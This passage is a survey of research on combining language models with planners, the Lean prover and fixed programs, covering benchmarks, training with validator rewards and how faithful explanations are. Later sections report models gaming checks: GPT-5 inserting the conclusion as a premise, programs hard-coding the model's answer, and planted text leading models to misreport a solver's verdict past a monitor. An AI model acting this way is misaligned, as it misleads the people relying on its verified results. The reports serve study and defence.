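In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine models with the planner Fast Downward and concluded that models still needed a classical planner for consistent results. Newer models have weakened that conclusion. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new planning tasks for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which now includes models from 2026. The tasks cover eight domains from an international planning competition, and some have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps.

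The models received each task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the notation that planners use. One PDDL file lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and another gives the starting state and the goal. The models could not use tools. VAL discarded invalid plans but gave the models no feedback. In a second version of the test, random strings replaced all the meaningful names, which makes no difference to a planner.

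| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a widely used planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition winner | 234 | 234 |

VAL had the same limited role with every model, so the rise from 20 solved tasks with GPT-4.1 to 205 with GPT-5 must come from the models themselves. Corrêa and colleagues think reasoning training is the likely cause.

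Random names still reduce every model's score, but much less than they did in 2023. Some of Gemini's success may come from remembering similar tasks, since its written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. But that can't explain everything, because on the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with ordinary ones.

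The results differed greatly between domains. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners, compared with 30 for the planner Scorpion Maidu. In a domain about planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the planner solved 31. Using the better system for each domain would have solved 279 tasks, but someone with a new domain wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Running both and validating Gemini's plans would avoid that choice.

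Planners need far less computing power. Each had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and 30 minutes per task, and they solved some tasks in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GB of graphics memory. Planners also remain clearly better at finding the shortest possible plan, which this test did not require. For someone who already has the PDDL files, a planner is the obvious first choice. The test gives little evidence about which to choose with only an English description, because the models also received the PDDL files.

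Gemini failed 115 tasks. A loop with error reports might recover many of them, but Corrêa and colleagues did not try it.

### Training on a validator's verdicts

A validator can also supply the reward for training. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) did this with a 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They first trained it to copy a planner's plans, using 40,000 examples from ten domains. After three passes through the data, it wrote valid plans for 82.9% of new tasks in those domains.

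In another version, they replaced most of the copying with GRPO. The model wrote three plans for each task, and VAL's result determined the reward:

- 1 for a valid plan that reaches the goal;
- 0.1 for a plan that runs but misses the goal;
- −0.1 for a plan with a step whose conditions don't hold;
- 0 for a syntax error or any other failure.

One pass of copying examples and one of GRPO gave 78.1%, while three passes of copying in the same compact notation gave 72.2%, so the validator's verdicts were a useful training signal. The examples were still needed, because without the first pass of copying, the model almost never wrote a valid plan and so received too few rewards to learn from. The GRPO pass also took about five times as long as a pass of copying. Oddly, the reward scale gives a plan with a syntax error a higher reward than a readable plan with one forbidden step.

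No version produced a valid plan for any of the 500 tasks from two domains missing from the training data. The plans rarely broke the rules, but they looped without reaching the goal. A model can therefore score highly on familiar domains and fail completely on others, though two domains and one very small model are not enough to show that such training never transfers.

Verma, La and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*. They trained models to write down the state before and after each action, and VAL checked every transition. Some models learned only whether a step was valid, while others also learned which condition had failed. The best model reached 94%. Verma and colleagues report a gain of 66 points over the untrained baseline and conclude that the skill carries over to other domains. Their result might differ from Belcamino's because they trained models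 on the reason for each step instead of on whole plans, but the two studies also used different models and tests.

After either kind of training, the model writes plans by itself. Keeping VAL as a final filter would restore the guarantee against invalid plans and add little computation, because checking a plan takes far less than finding one.

### What Lean checks

The most common tool for checking language models' mathematical proofs is Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Lean treats a statement as a *type*, which describes a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel checks the proof by checking that the object has the right type.

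For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can write the numbers as 2*j* and 2*k*, because an even number is twice some whole number. It must then supply a whole number whose double is 2*j* + 2*k*. The right choice is *j* + *k*, and Lean can confirm the equation with the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If a model supplies *j* × *k* instead, the proof fails and Lean displays the equation it could not establish. The model can use this message to correct the proof, just as it uses VAL's report to correct a plan.

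People and models usually write commands called tactics, such as "use induction", and Lean builds the proof object from them. A bad tactic cannot make a false statement pass, because the kernel checks the finished object. Lean lets authors leave gaps, marked with the placeholder *sorry*, so that they can work on a proof in pieces. A test must therefore reject any proof that still contains *sorry*.

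Developers also use Lean to train specialised provers, by having a model write many proofs and rewarding those that Lean accepts. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was trained this way and solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated them into Lean. Other specialised provers include DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover and Seed-Prover. Since Lean still checks the models' final proofs, this is a form of training through the layer.

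### The same model with and without Lean

*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici et al., 2025) took the other approach and gave Lean to a general model without further training. The model outlines a proof in words, turns each step into a Lean statement with the placeholder *sorry* instead of a proof, and then fills the gaps one at a time. It can compile the file, see what remains to be proved, and search Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics. A separate copy of the model checks that the finished file compiles and has no gaps.

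The table compares Ax-Prover with the model inside it, Claude Sonnet 4, and with the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

| Test | Sonnet 4 without Lean tools | Ax-Prover with Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | 5% | 51% | 28% |
| Abstract algebra | 8% | 64% | 24% |
| Quantum theory, harder half | 18% | 92% | 48% |

Ax-Prover uses the same weights as Sonnet 4 alone, so training cannot explain the difference between the first two columns. But Lean's feedback is not the only other cause. Sonnet 4 had one attempt at each proof, while Ax-Prover could call the model up to 200 times. On the hardest competition problems, it made about 100 tool calls per proof, mostly to edit the file and check for errors. A fairer test of the feedback would let Sonnet 4 write many proofs without seeing any error messages and keep one that Lean accepts.

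The comparison with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 has the same weakness, since that model also had only one attempt and no tools. Breen and colleagues think its narrower training matters too. The quantum problems define terms that Mathlib does not contain, such as "observable". DeepSeek-Prover-V2 misread one of these definitions, while Ax-Prover could inspect it and try again. Specialised models can also fall behind changes to Lean. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a theorem name that Mathlib had marked as outdated almost two months before the model's release, whereas Ax-Prover can look up the current name.

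### Attempts, scores and costs

Extra attempts matter as much in proving theorems as in planning. PutnamBench contains 660 Lean versions of problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. Breen and colleagues ran Ax-Prover on it with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and took the other systems' results from the public ranking at the time.

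| System | Type | Problems solved | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | General model with a specialised prover | 462 (70%) | Probably about 1,840 calls to its parts |
| Seed-Prover | Specialised prover | 329 (50%) | "Medium" setting, with parallel revisions |
| Ax-Prover | General model with Lean tools | 92 (14%) | One, with up to 400 calls |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialised prover | 86 (13%) | 184 |
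| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialised prover | 47 (7%) | 1,024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model without tools | 3 (0.5%) | One |

Ax-Prover beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with a single long attempt, but the two best systems used specialised training and solved several times as many problems. They also used much more computation, so the ranking can't show how much of their lead came from training.

Ax-Prover cost about $4 per problem in the earlier tests. One attempt with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 cost about 30 cents, but Breen and colleagues estimate that 1,024 attempts would cost about $307. They also had to rent and set up eight high-end graphics processors to run DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whereas Ax-Prover calls a commercial model over the internet.

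General models soon clearly caught up on problems like those in the Putnam competition. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connected Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, to Lean without training any of the models. Using Claude Opus 4.5, the system solved all 12 problems from the 2025 competition. AxiomProver, a closed system, also solved all 12, the specialised Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 and the company Harmonic's Aristotle solved ten. Twelve problems are too few to rank systems with such close scores.

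Most problems had a budget of about $50, but B6 received about $300 and A5, the hardest, about $1,000, for a total of roughly $1,800. Numina-Lean-Agent took 34 hours on A5, compared with less than nine for AxiomProver. Liu and colleagues had found that the model lost track of its instructions when the record of its work grew too long, so they gave the central step of A5 to a separate agent.

Lean's feedback only partly explains this success. The system solved 11 problems with a tool that wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language, compared with four without it, and the separate agent solved one more, A5. The tool used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write a proof, criticise it and revise it for up to 20 rounds, and accepted a proof only if Gemini approved it three times. Gemini could still approve a wrong proof, but Claude translated the informal proofs into Lean's formal language, and Lean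 checked the translation.

In one experiment, revising a proof also worked better than starting over repeatedly. On problem B4, the system succeeded after five rounds of revising the informal proof, while ten independent informal proofs did not lead to a Lean proof. The Blocksworld tests lacked this kind of comparison, but this one covers a single problem, and the feedback came from Gemini rather than Lean.

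### What these comparisons leave open

*A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) notes that, a few years ago, general models wrote Lean so poorly that developers often had to fine-tune them. Recent general models have largely closed that gap. Much of the skill the loop relies on therefore comes from training, but laboratories don't publish enough to show how much Lean that training included.

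The same paper tested a very simple agent with three main parts: repeated correction of the proof, a memory of earlier work, and tools for searching Lean's libraries. The search tools helped much less than the other two parts. This suggests that correction and memory account for most of what such a system adds to the model, although it doesn't show how the same model would perform after training on the results of Lean's proof checks.

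To separate the effect of training on Lean's verdicts from the effect of using its error reports, researchers would need to train a copy of a general model on the verdicts, then test the original and the copy with and without error reports, all on the same budget. None of the comparisons here does this. Ax-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 differ in underlying model, training, tools and number of attempts, so their scores can show which system to use but not why it works better.

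### A proof that covers every task

In September 2026, Stein, Jain and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol for a program that solves every task in a planning domain, together with a Lean proof that it does. They obtained programs with computer-checked proofs for 12 of 13 standard domains.

One of the domains is the one about spanners. A man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where there are loose nuts to tighten. Spanners lie along the way, and each works only once. The program tells him to pick up every spanner he passes and to use a different one on each nut. The theorem has two parts for every permitted starting state and goal:

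- each action in the program's plan is possible when its turn comes;
- the final state satisfies the goal.

Earlier systems had written programs that solved every task in their test sets, but people had to check by hand whether the programs would always succeed. Automatic proofs had covered only very simple cases, such as clearing a single block or delivering parcels with one vehicle. Once a program is proved correct, it needs no further calls to a model and no validation of individual plans, whereas Gemini has to write a new plan for each of the 45 spanner tasks and VAL has to check each one.

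Stein and colleagues convert the PDDL rules into Lean with a fixed program, so the model cannot mistranslate them. But PDDL does not specify which tasks can occur, so the researchers have to specify this with separate constraints. For the spanner domain, the constraints must ensure that there are enough spanners for the nuts. If they don't, some tasks are impossible, so the theorem is false and no proof exists.

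The opposite mistake, making the constraints too strict, is more dangerous. If the constraints allowed only tasks with one nut, Lean could accept a proof for a program that fails on tasks with two. If they contradicted one another, no task would satisfy them, and the theorem would hold for any program.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what someone meant. For example, subtraction in Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that *a* − *b* is never negative, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A model that chose the wrong type of number while translating a problem could produce a valid proof that doesn't solve the original problem.

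Such errors are common enough to affect the tests. The competition problems in the Ax-Prover study come from a collection in which a model translated about 81% of the statements. Ax-Prover found that some were badly posed and reported the errors. Liu and colleagues used the Seed-Prover team's Lean statements of the Putnam problems, so the score of 12 out of 12 doesn't measure translation from English.

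Working in Lean can also expose mistakes in the original mathematics. Over two days, a cryptography researcher used Ax-Prover on a laptop to check a published result and found a subtle gap in the informal argument. When Liu and colleagues worked with a mathematician on a recent paper about inequalities, their agent detected that some of the formal statements were wrong and changed them. Such changes are useful, but a person has to confirm that the new statement is still the intended one.

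Plans have the same problem. If the PDDL file for a delivery company omits the trucks' weight limit, VAL will accept a plan that overloads them. Training may not fix this if the only feedback comes from a planner. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) trains a model to write and repair PDDL files using a planner's diagnostics, without any files written by people. Those diagnostics can reveal a syntax error or an impossible goal, but not a missing weight limit, because the planner isn't given the original request.

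People still have to check the formal statement of the question, though this is usually much less work than checking the answer. Numina-Lean-Agent's proof of problem A5 is 3,263 lines long, but a reader who trusts Lean's kernel only has to read the theorem statement and the definitions it uses.

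## Reading symbols from images and text for a fixed program

A simple program can solve some problems once it has the right inputs. To add five handwritten numbers, for example, it needs something to read them first. A developer can prompt a frozen model to do the reading, or train a smaller network using only the program's final answers as feedback. Stein and Naik compared the two methods and argue that prompting makes most of this training unnecessary. Their results support this best for text about family relationships. The trained networks were clearly more accurate on three of the five tests, and flawed programs explain only part of that lead.

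### Learning digits from their total

In Sum5, the simplest of the tests, the input is five images of handwritten digits and the only label is their total. There are 5,631 different sequences of five digits that add up to 20, so a single example with that total reveals little about what any one image shows.

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents a programming language for training through the layer in such cases. The network gives each image a probability for every digit, and the program computes the probability of the correct total. Suppose two images have a total of 5, and the network gives the first a 0.6 chance of being a 2 and 0.4 of being a 1, and the second a 0.7 chance of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 4. The total can come from 2 + 3, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, or from 1 + 4, with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so its probability is 0.54.

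Training raises that number, which pushes the network towards 2 + 3 because that pair is already more likely. If 1 and 4 had been more likely, the same label would have pushed the network towards the wrong pair. Other examples correct such mistakes, because the same network reads every image. Five images of a 7, for instance, add up to 35 only if the network doesn't consistently read a 7 as another digit.

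The number of combinations grows quickly. With four digits, the older system DeepProbLog took 40 days to process 4,000 examples. Scallop can ignore all but the most likely combinations, and when it kept three, it processed 15,000 examples in 77 seconds.

Supplying the rules can also greatly reduce the training data needed. In a maze game, a network trained through a Scallop program won 99.4% of games after 50 practice games, while a network trained end to end won 84.9% after 50,000. Li and colleagues note that the program contained the rules of the game, which the other network had to learn.

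### Results on five tests

Stein and Naik prompted 11 frozen models with a few examples and passed the models' readings to a program. They compared the results with Scallop and with ISED, a training method that Solko-Breslin, Choi and colleagues described in *Data-Efficient Learning with Neural Programs* (2024). ISED runs the program on a sample of possible readings and uses the results to estimate which readings to make more probable, so the program doesn't have to be differentiable.

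| Test | Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model | Training's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | Add five handwritten digits | 97.5% (Scallop) | 86.0% (GPT-4o) | 11.5 |
| HWF5 | Evaluate a handwritten formula with three digits and two operators | 96.6% (Scallop) | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 25.6 |
| Leaf | Name the plant from a photo of a leaf | 82.3% (ISED) | 50.9% (GPT-4o) | 31.4 |
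| CLUTRR | Work out how two people in a story are related | 40.0% (Scallop) | 79.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | −39.0 |
| CLEVR | Answer a question about an image of geometric objects | 75.0% (Scallop) | 90.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | −15.0 |

Small differences in digit-reading accuracy lead to larger differences in sum accuracy, because one misread digit usually makes the sum wrong. If errors are independent, 97.5% accuracy on Sum5 corresponds to reading about 99.5% of digits correctly, and 86% corresponds to about 97%.

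Larger models generally read symbols more accurately. The Qwen models with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters scored 8%, 60% and 79% on Sum5, and 25%, 65% and 90% on CLEVR. Stein and Naik conclude that training specialised networks brings diminishing returns as general models grow. However, the larger Llama model did worse than the smaller one on Leaf, and the largest InternVL model scored zero on HWF5, where one half its size scored 14%. All these models are from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably narrow the gap further, at least on digits.

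Scores also fell less with prompting when the researchers added 3% random noise to the images, too little to make them hard to see. On HWF5 the trained system lost 21 points and the prompted one lost 6, and on Leaf they lost 11 and 6. If these losses apply to the scores in the table, the trained system would still lead on noisy images, by about 76% to 65% on HWF5 and 71% to 45% on Leaf. On Sum5, however, noise pushed the trained network below the prompted model. Training on slightly noisy images might prevent some of the trained systems' losses.

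### Right answers from wrong symbols

A network trained only on final answers can learn reasoning shortcuts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* illustrates this with a training set of two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both totals right.

More sums would expose that mistake, but some shortcuts remain however much data there is. Suppose a self-driving car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two still stops whenever it should, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the confusion. If engineers use the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, it could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules and removes them by adding constraints.

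Stein and Naik looked for wrong symbols in their own tests by examining the problems that Scallop got right and prompting got wrong. Scallop had read the symbols correctly in none of these problems on CLUTRR, 14% on CLEVR and 16% on Leaf. The paper gives no figures for Sum5 or HWF5. In one CLUTRR story, the prompted model extracted the right relationships, but the program could not derive an answer from them. For the same story, Scallop's network wrongly extracted that Benjamin was Timothy's son, and the program then reached the correct answer.

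These low percentages partly reflect how the researchers selected the problems. If correct symbols lead a flawed program to a wrong answer, any system that gets the right answer from the same program must have misread something. The figures therefore don't show how often trained networks misread symbols in general. *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* (2023) measured symbol-reading accuracy on CLUTRR. A model trained through Scallop on final answers alone identified 84.7% of individual relationships correctly, compared with 85.3% for a model trained on a label for every relationship.

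The program for Leaf is a decision tree, based on a plant database, that uses the leaf's edge, shape and texture. For one photo, Gemini labeled the edge as smooth and the texture as glossy, while Scallop's network labeled the edge as finely toothed and the texture as smooth. Only Scallop's labels led to the right species, although neither the edge nor the texture is clear from the photo.

The dataset has no labels for these features, so Stein and Naik asked ten people to judge 45 disagreements between the two systems, 15 for each feature. The raters rejected Scallop's reading 59% of the time for edges, 60% for shapes and 47% for textures. Agreement among the raters was 0.32 for edges, 0.34 for shapes and 0.05 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They leaned only slightly towards Gemini on edges and shapes, and could not reliably judge texture. The study required no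 botanical knowledge, and the raters spent about eight seconds on each question.

Some of Scallop's readings may be true of the plant without being visible in the photo. One folded leaf looked oblong, and Gemini answered "oblong", but Scallop answered "elliptical", the correct shape for the species. A network could learn to recognise a species by its overall appearance and then output whatever features the decision tree needs. The answer would be right, but the network would not have read the features given as reasons from the photo, much as ITA's argument scores can stop measuring argument quality.

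### How far the results support prompting

Stein and Naik point to ambiguous handwriting to explain training's lead on Sum5 and HWF5. Flawed programs can't explain it, because both programs do ordinary arithmetic. In one example, the last digit looks like a 1 but is labelled 2, and only Scallop's network read it as a 2. They suggest that the network memorised the image. If the image came from the test set, the network can't have memorised it, but it may have learned how the writers in this dataset tend to form a 2. This would help with reading more of the same handwriting but might hurt accuracy elsewhere.

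On Leaf, the program probably accounts for more of the 31-point gap, because it depends on features that a photo may not show. A frozen model might do better if asked to name the species directly. But the human ratings are too inconsistent to show how much of the gap comes from the program and how much from poor reading.

Prompting leads on the other two tests partly because the trained systems in the comparison are weak. On CLUTRR, *Improved Logical Reasoning of Language Models via Differentiable Symbolic Programming* reports 61% for a model trained through Scallop, compared with the 40% in the table. The setups may differ, but the best prompted model would still be 18 points ahead of the higher figure.

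On CLEVR, better training reverses the result. The system in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) trained on 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the training set, and scored 98.9%, almost nine points above the best prompted model. It learned colours, shapes, sizes and materials from questions and answers alone, though a separate component for locating objects had learned from labelled outlines. It identified about 99% of the properties correctly, so training through a program can produce correct symbols. CLEVR's questions combine these properties in many ways, so few misreadings would probably fit all the answers.

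The case for prompting is therefore strongest on CLUTRR, where the input is ordinary prose. Stein and Naik also accept that fine-tuning a large general model will often be better than prompting it, and that specialised fields with little pre-training data may require fine-tuning.

### When test images differ from training images

What to fine-tune matters as much as whether to do it. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested this with a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. They used three tasks:

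- **Addition:** add two handwritten numbers.
- **Odd or even:** decide whether a row of handwritten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.
- **Shapes:** decide whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was fine-tuned on 10,000 images per task, each with three objects (or three digits per number for addition), and then tested with three, five and seven objects or digits. The prompt stated the rule, which stayed the same throughout.

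In their own method, VLC, the vision-language model reads the objects and a fixed logical circuit applies the rule. They tested it with the frozen model and with a version fine-tuned only to read objects. They also tested two earlier systems. In Prism, a language model applies the rule to what the vision-language model reads. In ViperGPT, GPT-4o writes a program that calls an object detector and the vision-language model. The table gives accuracy with three, five and seven objects.

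| Method | Addition | Odd or even | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, frozen | 27%, 7%, 2% | 72%, 50%, 50% | 65%, 62%, 67% |
| End-to-end fine-tuning | 80%, 3%, 1% | 100%, 47%, 52% | 100%, 64%, 58% |
| Prism | 50%, 46%, 31% | 51%, 50%, 51% | 58%, 55%, 56% |
| ViperGPT | 20%, 2%, 0% | 86%, 45%, 43% | 97%, 91%, 85% |
| VLC, frozen model | 55%, 58%, 52% | 97%, 73%, 60% | 96%, 90%, 92% |
| VLC, reading fine-tuned | 86%, 68%, 53% | 100%, 91%, 84% | 100%, 99%, 97% |

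End-to-end fine-tuning gave nearly perfect results on two tasks with three objects, but with more digits its odd-or-even answers were no better than guesses. VLC's circuit applies the rule correctly to any number of objects, so all its errors come from misreading them. Fine-tuning the model that reads the objects improved accuracy in all nine settings. That model learned from labels for the objects themselves, not from training through the circuit. Someone has to provide these labels, but they leave little room for the model to learn shortcuts.

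Here too, VLC could answer correctly despite misreading an image, even without training. With seven shapes, the frozen model read every object correctly in only 62% of images, yet VLC gave the right answer in 92%. A misread colour often doesn't affect whether the rule holds.

End-to-end fine-tuning did not always fail. With another model, InternVL3.5-8B, it kept 98% accuracy on seven shapes, the same as VLC, but on seven-digit addition it scored 13% and VLC scored 79%. Changes in appearance also reduced accuracy less than extra objects did, if the symbols were familiar. The fine-tuned Qwen model's accuracy on three-digit addition barely changed when the digits were red, and fell from 80% to 64% when they were rotated by ten degrees. Its accuracy on shapes fell from 100% to 80% with colours it had not seen in training, while VLC with fine-tuned reading scored 98%. With new shapes, the Qwen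 model scored 73% and the same version of VLC scored 81%.

Prism probably underestimates language models, because it prompted the model to give only the answer. Counting the 1s in a short row should be much easier for a model that could write out its steps.

Chen and colleagues also tested dashcam images, where the system must identify 21 features of the scene and decide which of four actions are safe. VLC with fine-tuned reading was the most accurate method, both on ordinary test images and on images with new combinations of safe actions. But reading remained a serious weakness, as the model read all 21 features correctly in only 37% of the ordinary images and 32% of those with new combinations.

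VLC also depends on people to supply the rule in symbolic form. Formulas that a 7-billion-parameter language model wrote from a description gave the right result for 80% of possible inputs on the odd-or-even task and for less than 1% on addition. As part of ViperGPT, GPT-4o wrote correct programs for all three tasks, but ViperGPT still failed at addition because its object detector could not pick out the individual digits.

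## What users can inspect and correct, and what stays hidden

Designers of argument graphs and solver pipelines often accept somewhat lower accuracy for answers that users can trace and dispute. The displayed arguments or formulas can fully explain how such a system calculated its answer, but not why the model wrote them. In one direct test, reasoning models had usually worked out a complete answer before writing the program that was meant to find it.

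### Two senses of a faithful explanation

A faithful explanation states what determined the output. An explanation is faithful to the calculation if the displayed symbols alone determined the answer, and faithful to the model if it also shows what led the model to produce those symbols.

Designers can guarantee that an argument graph accurately shows the calculation that produced the answer. Freedman and colleagues compare the graph to a decision tree, which explains its own output because the program only follows the tree. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* calls this "procedural faithfulness". In the Kepler example, the graph shows that the supporting argument scored 0.85, but not why. The model may have based the score on an assessment of the argument, or it may have already favoured "true" and scored the argument to match.

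Even the guarantee about the calculation can fail when a model puts the result into words. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies systems in which a solver looks for a counterexample to a property. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists, so the property holds. Huang and Deng planted misleading text in the material that five open models read before reporting the result. The models could then repeat "unsatisfiable" correctly and still tell the user that the property failed. A monitor that checked only the repeated verdict would miss the error. The reliable fix is to have ordinary code derive the conclusion from the solver's verdict, as ArgLLMs do when they compare the claim's strength with 0.5.

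### When the answer comes before the program

The model may reach an answer first and then write arguments or formulas to fit it. In that case, the symbols would still determine the output, but they would add nothing to the model's own judgement.

This objection can be tested on reasoning models, because they write a long reasoning trace before the program. For *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025), Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues read 160 traces by hand. Fewer than half of DeepSeek-R1's traces were mainly about writing the program. In many of the others, the model tried to solve the problem, and some of these traces led to programs that only printed the model's answer.

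Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured this on a larger scale in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. They gave three newer models calendar, meeting, logic-grid and Blocksworld problems, with instructions to leave the solving to the program. Another model then classified 2,000 traces and programs, and the researchers checked its labels against samples labelled mostly by hand. In 77% of the traces, the reasoning already contained a complete answer.

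A program can use such an answer in several ways. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in three chairs. Ann must be to the left of Bob, and Cy cannot be in the first chair. In its trace, the model reaches the order Ann, Bob, Cy.

- A hard-coded program prints that order.
- A partly fixed program puts Cy in the third chair and searches for places for the other two.
- A steered program can search every order but tries the model's own order first.
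- An independent program searches under the stated conditions and ignores the model's answer.

Models often had an answer in advance but seldom built it into the program. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 were hard-coded, 88 partly fixed and 28 steered, about 9% in total. Forty of the hard-coded programs came from one model on one task, writing Python programs to plan meetings.

The difference matters when the answer in the model's trace is wrong. In those cases, none of the 19 hard-coded programs and only one of the 13 partly fixed ones gave a correct result. Of the 84 independent programs, 32% were right, so a real search can correct the model's answer. But 37 of those 84 printed the same wrong answer as the trace, possibly because the model misread the problem once and carried the mistake into both. When the answer in the trace was right, each of the four kinds of program was correct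 at least 93% of the time, so testing outputs alone would not expose the hard-coded ones.

Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced solving by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues had much more success when they replaced names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T3", and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The share of traces containing any solving fell from 94% to 15%, with no loss of accuracy. A model that never sees the values can't fit a program to the answer, so hiding them gives stronger evidence about where the program came from than any trace could. The researchers tested this only on the calendar and meeting tasks, where the values separate cleanly from the structure of the problem. It would be hard to do the same for a claim about Kepler, because the model can't write any arguments without knowing whom the claim is about.

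### Formulas bent to reach a conclusion

A model could also cheat when translating a problem into logic, because it writes both the premises and the proof and could add a convenient premise. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, using Lean to check the proofs.

In one test, the model had to prove that the conclusion was true and, separately, that it was false. If the premises are consistent and the model translates them correctly, at most one of these proofs can succeed. Both succeeded for between 7 and 11 of the 203 problems from FOLIO, depending on the model and prompt. Most of those problems had premises that were already contradictory before translation, and at most four did not. When the models could not prove what was requested, they usually reported failure.

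Results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages and allowed no changes to the translation once the proof began. GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs, despite instructions not to. In more than half of these, it added the conclusion as a premise, which makes the proof trivial. It tended to do this after earlier attempts had failed. On FOLIO, its "true" and "false" answers were right about 70% of the time, compared with 94% when it translated and proved in one pass. A program can catch added premises by comparing the two files.

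DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed translation, but some of its translations were already wrong. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A careful translation needs a rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, identical to the conclusion, although its trace included a remark that this would make the theorem trivial. Its answer, "true", was correct. Lean accepted the proof, and the model that Kim and colleagues used to look for bad translations did not flag this one.

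### Checking symbols whatever their origin

Users can check a statement without knowing why the model wrote it. Anyone who compares DeepSeek-R1's formula with the original sentence can see that the formula leaves out Tokyo. If an argument cites a ban on Kepler's works, a historian can check whether the ban existed, even without knowing whether the model reasoned from it or added it afterwards.

This reply depends on someone doing the checking, which is difficult to automate. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) points out that programmers can run tests on code, but no program can directly test whether a formula means the same as a sentence, because the sentence relies on unstated conventions. Solvers don't help much either, because most of the errors of meaning that Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues found were wrongly stated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time, and these produce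 no error message.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes an indirect test of whether a translation into logic is faithful. A model translates a legal rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. On two Texas legal codes, rules that failed the test had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed, according to a separate automatic measure. Passing is only partial evidence of a faithful translation, because if the model drops an exception in the first translation, the exception will probably be missing from both formulas and they will match. But the English version could help a lawyer who can't read logic notice the missing exception.

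A user can find out whether an argument is true, but has no record to consult on whether it deserves a score of 0.85 or 0.65. Checking the displayed arguments also doesn't reveal a decisive one that the model left out, so users have to supply it from their own knowledge.

### How much accuracy the visible reasons carry

Designers can roughly measure how much an argument system's visible reasons contribute by removing the model's unexplained rating of the claim. In the original ArgLLM test, the two arguments alone achieved about two-thirds of the full system's gain over guessing, while the rating alone achieved nearly all of it.

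The arguments are therefore informative, but the rating already contains most of the same information. A user who reads them sees reasons that would often have been enough to produce the verdict, but they may not be the reasons that decided it.

Software could show users when the model's rating of a claim changes the verdict by computing the verdict twice, once with that rating and once with a neutral one. This needs no further call to the model. Suppose the model rates a claim at 0.9, its supporter at 0.6 and its attacker at 0.8. With the model's rating, the claim ends at 0.72 and the verdict is "true". With a neutral rating of 0.5, it ends at 0.4 and the verdict is "false". The user would then know that the displayed arguments count against the claim and that the "true" verdict depends on the model's unexplained rating.

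When the claim's own score is fixed at 0.5, as in ITA, all the accuracy has to come from the visible scores. The explanation is then faithful to the calculation, but it may not reflect the model's reasoning, because the trained scores may already include the model's overall assessment of the claim.

### How a chain of thought compares

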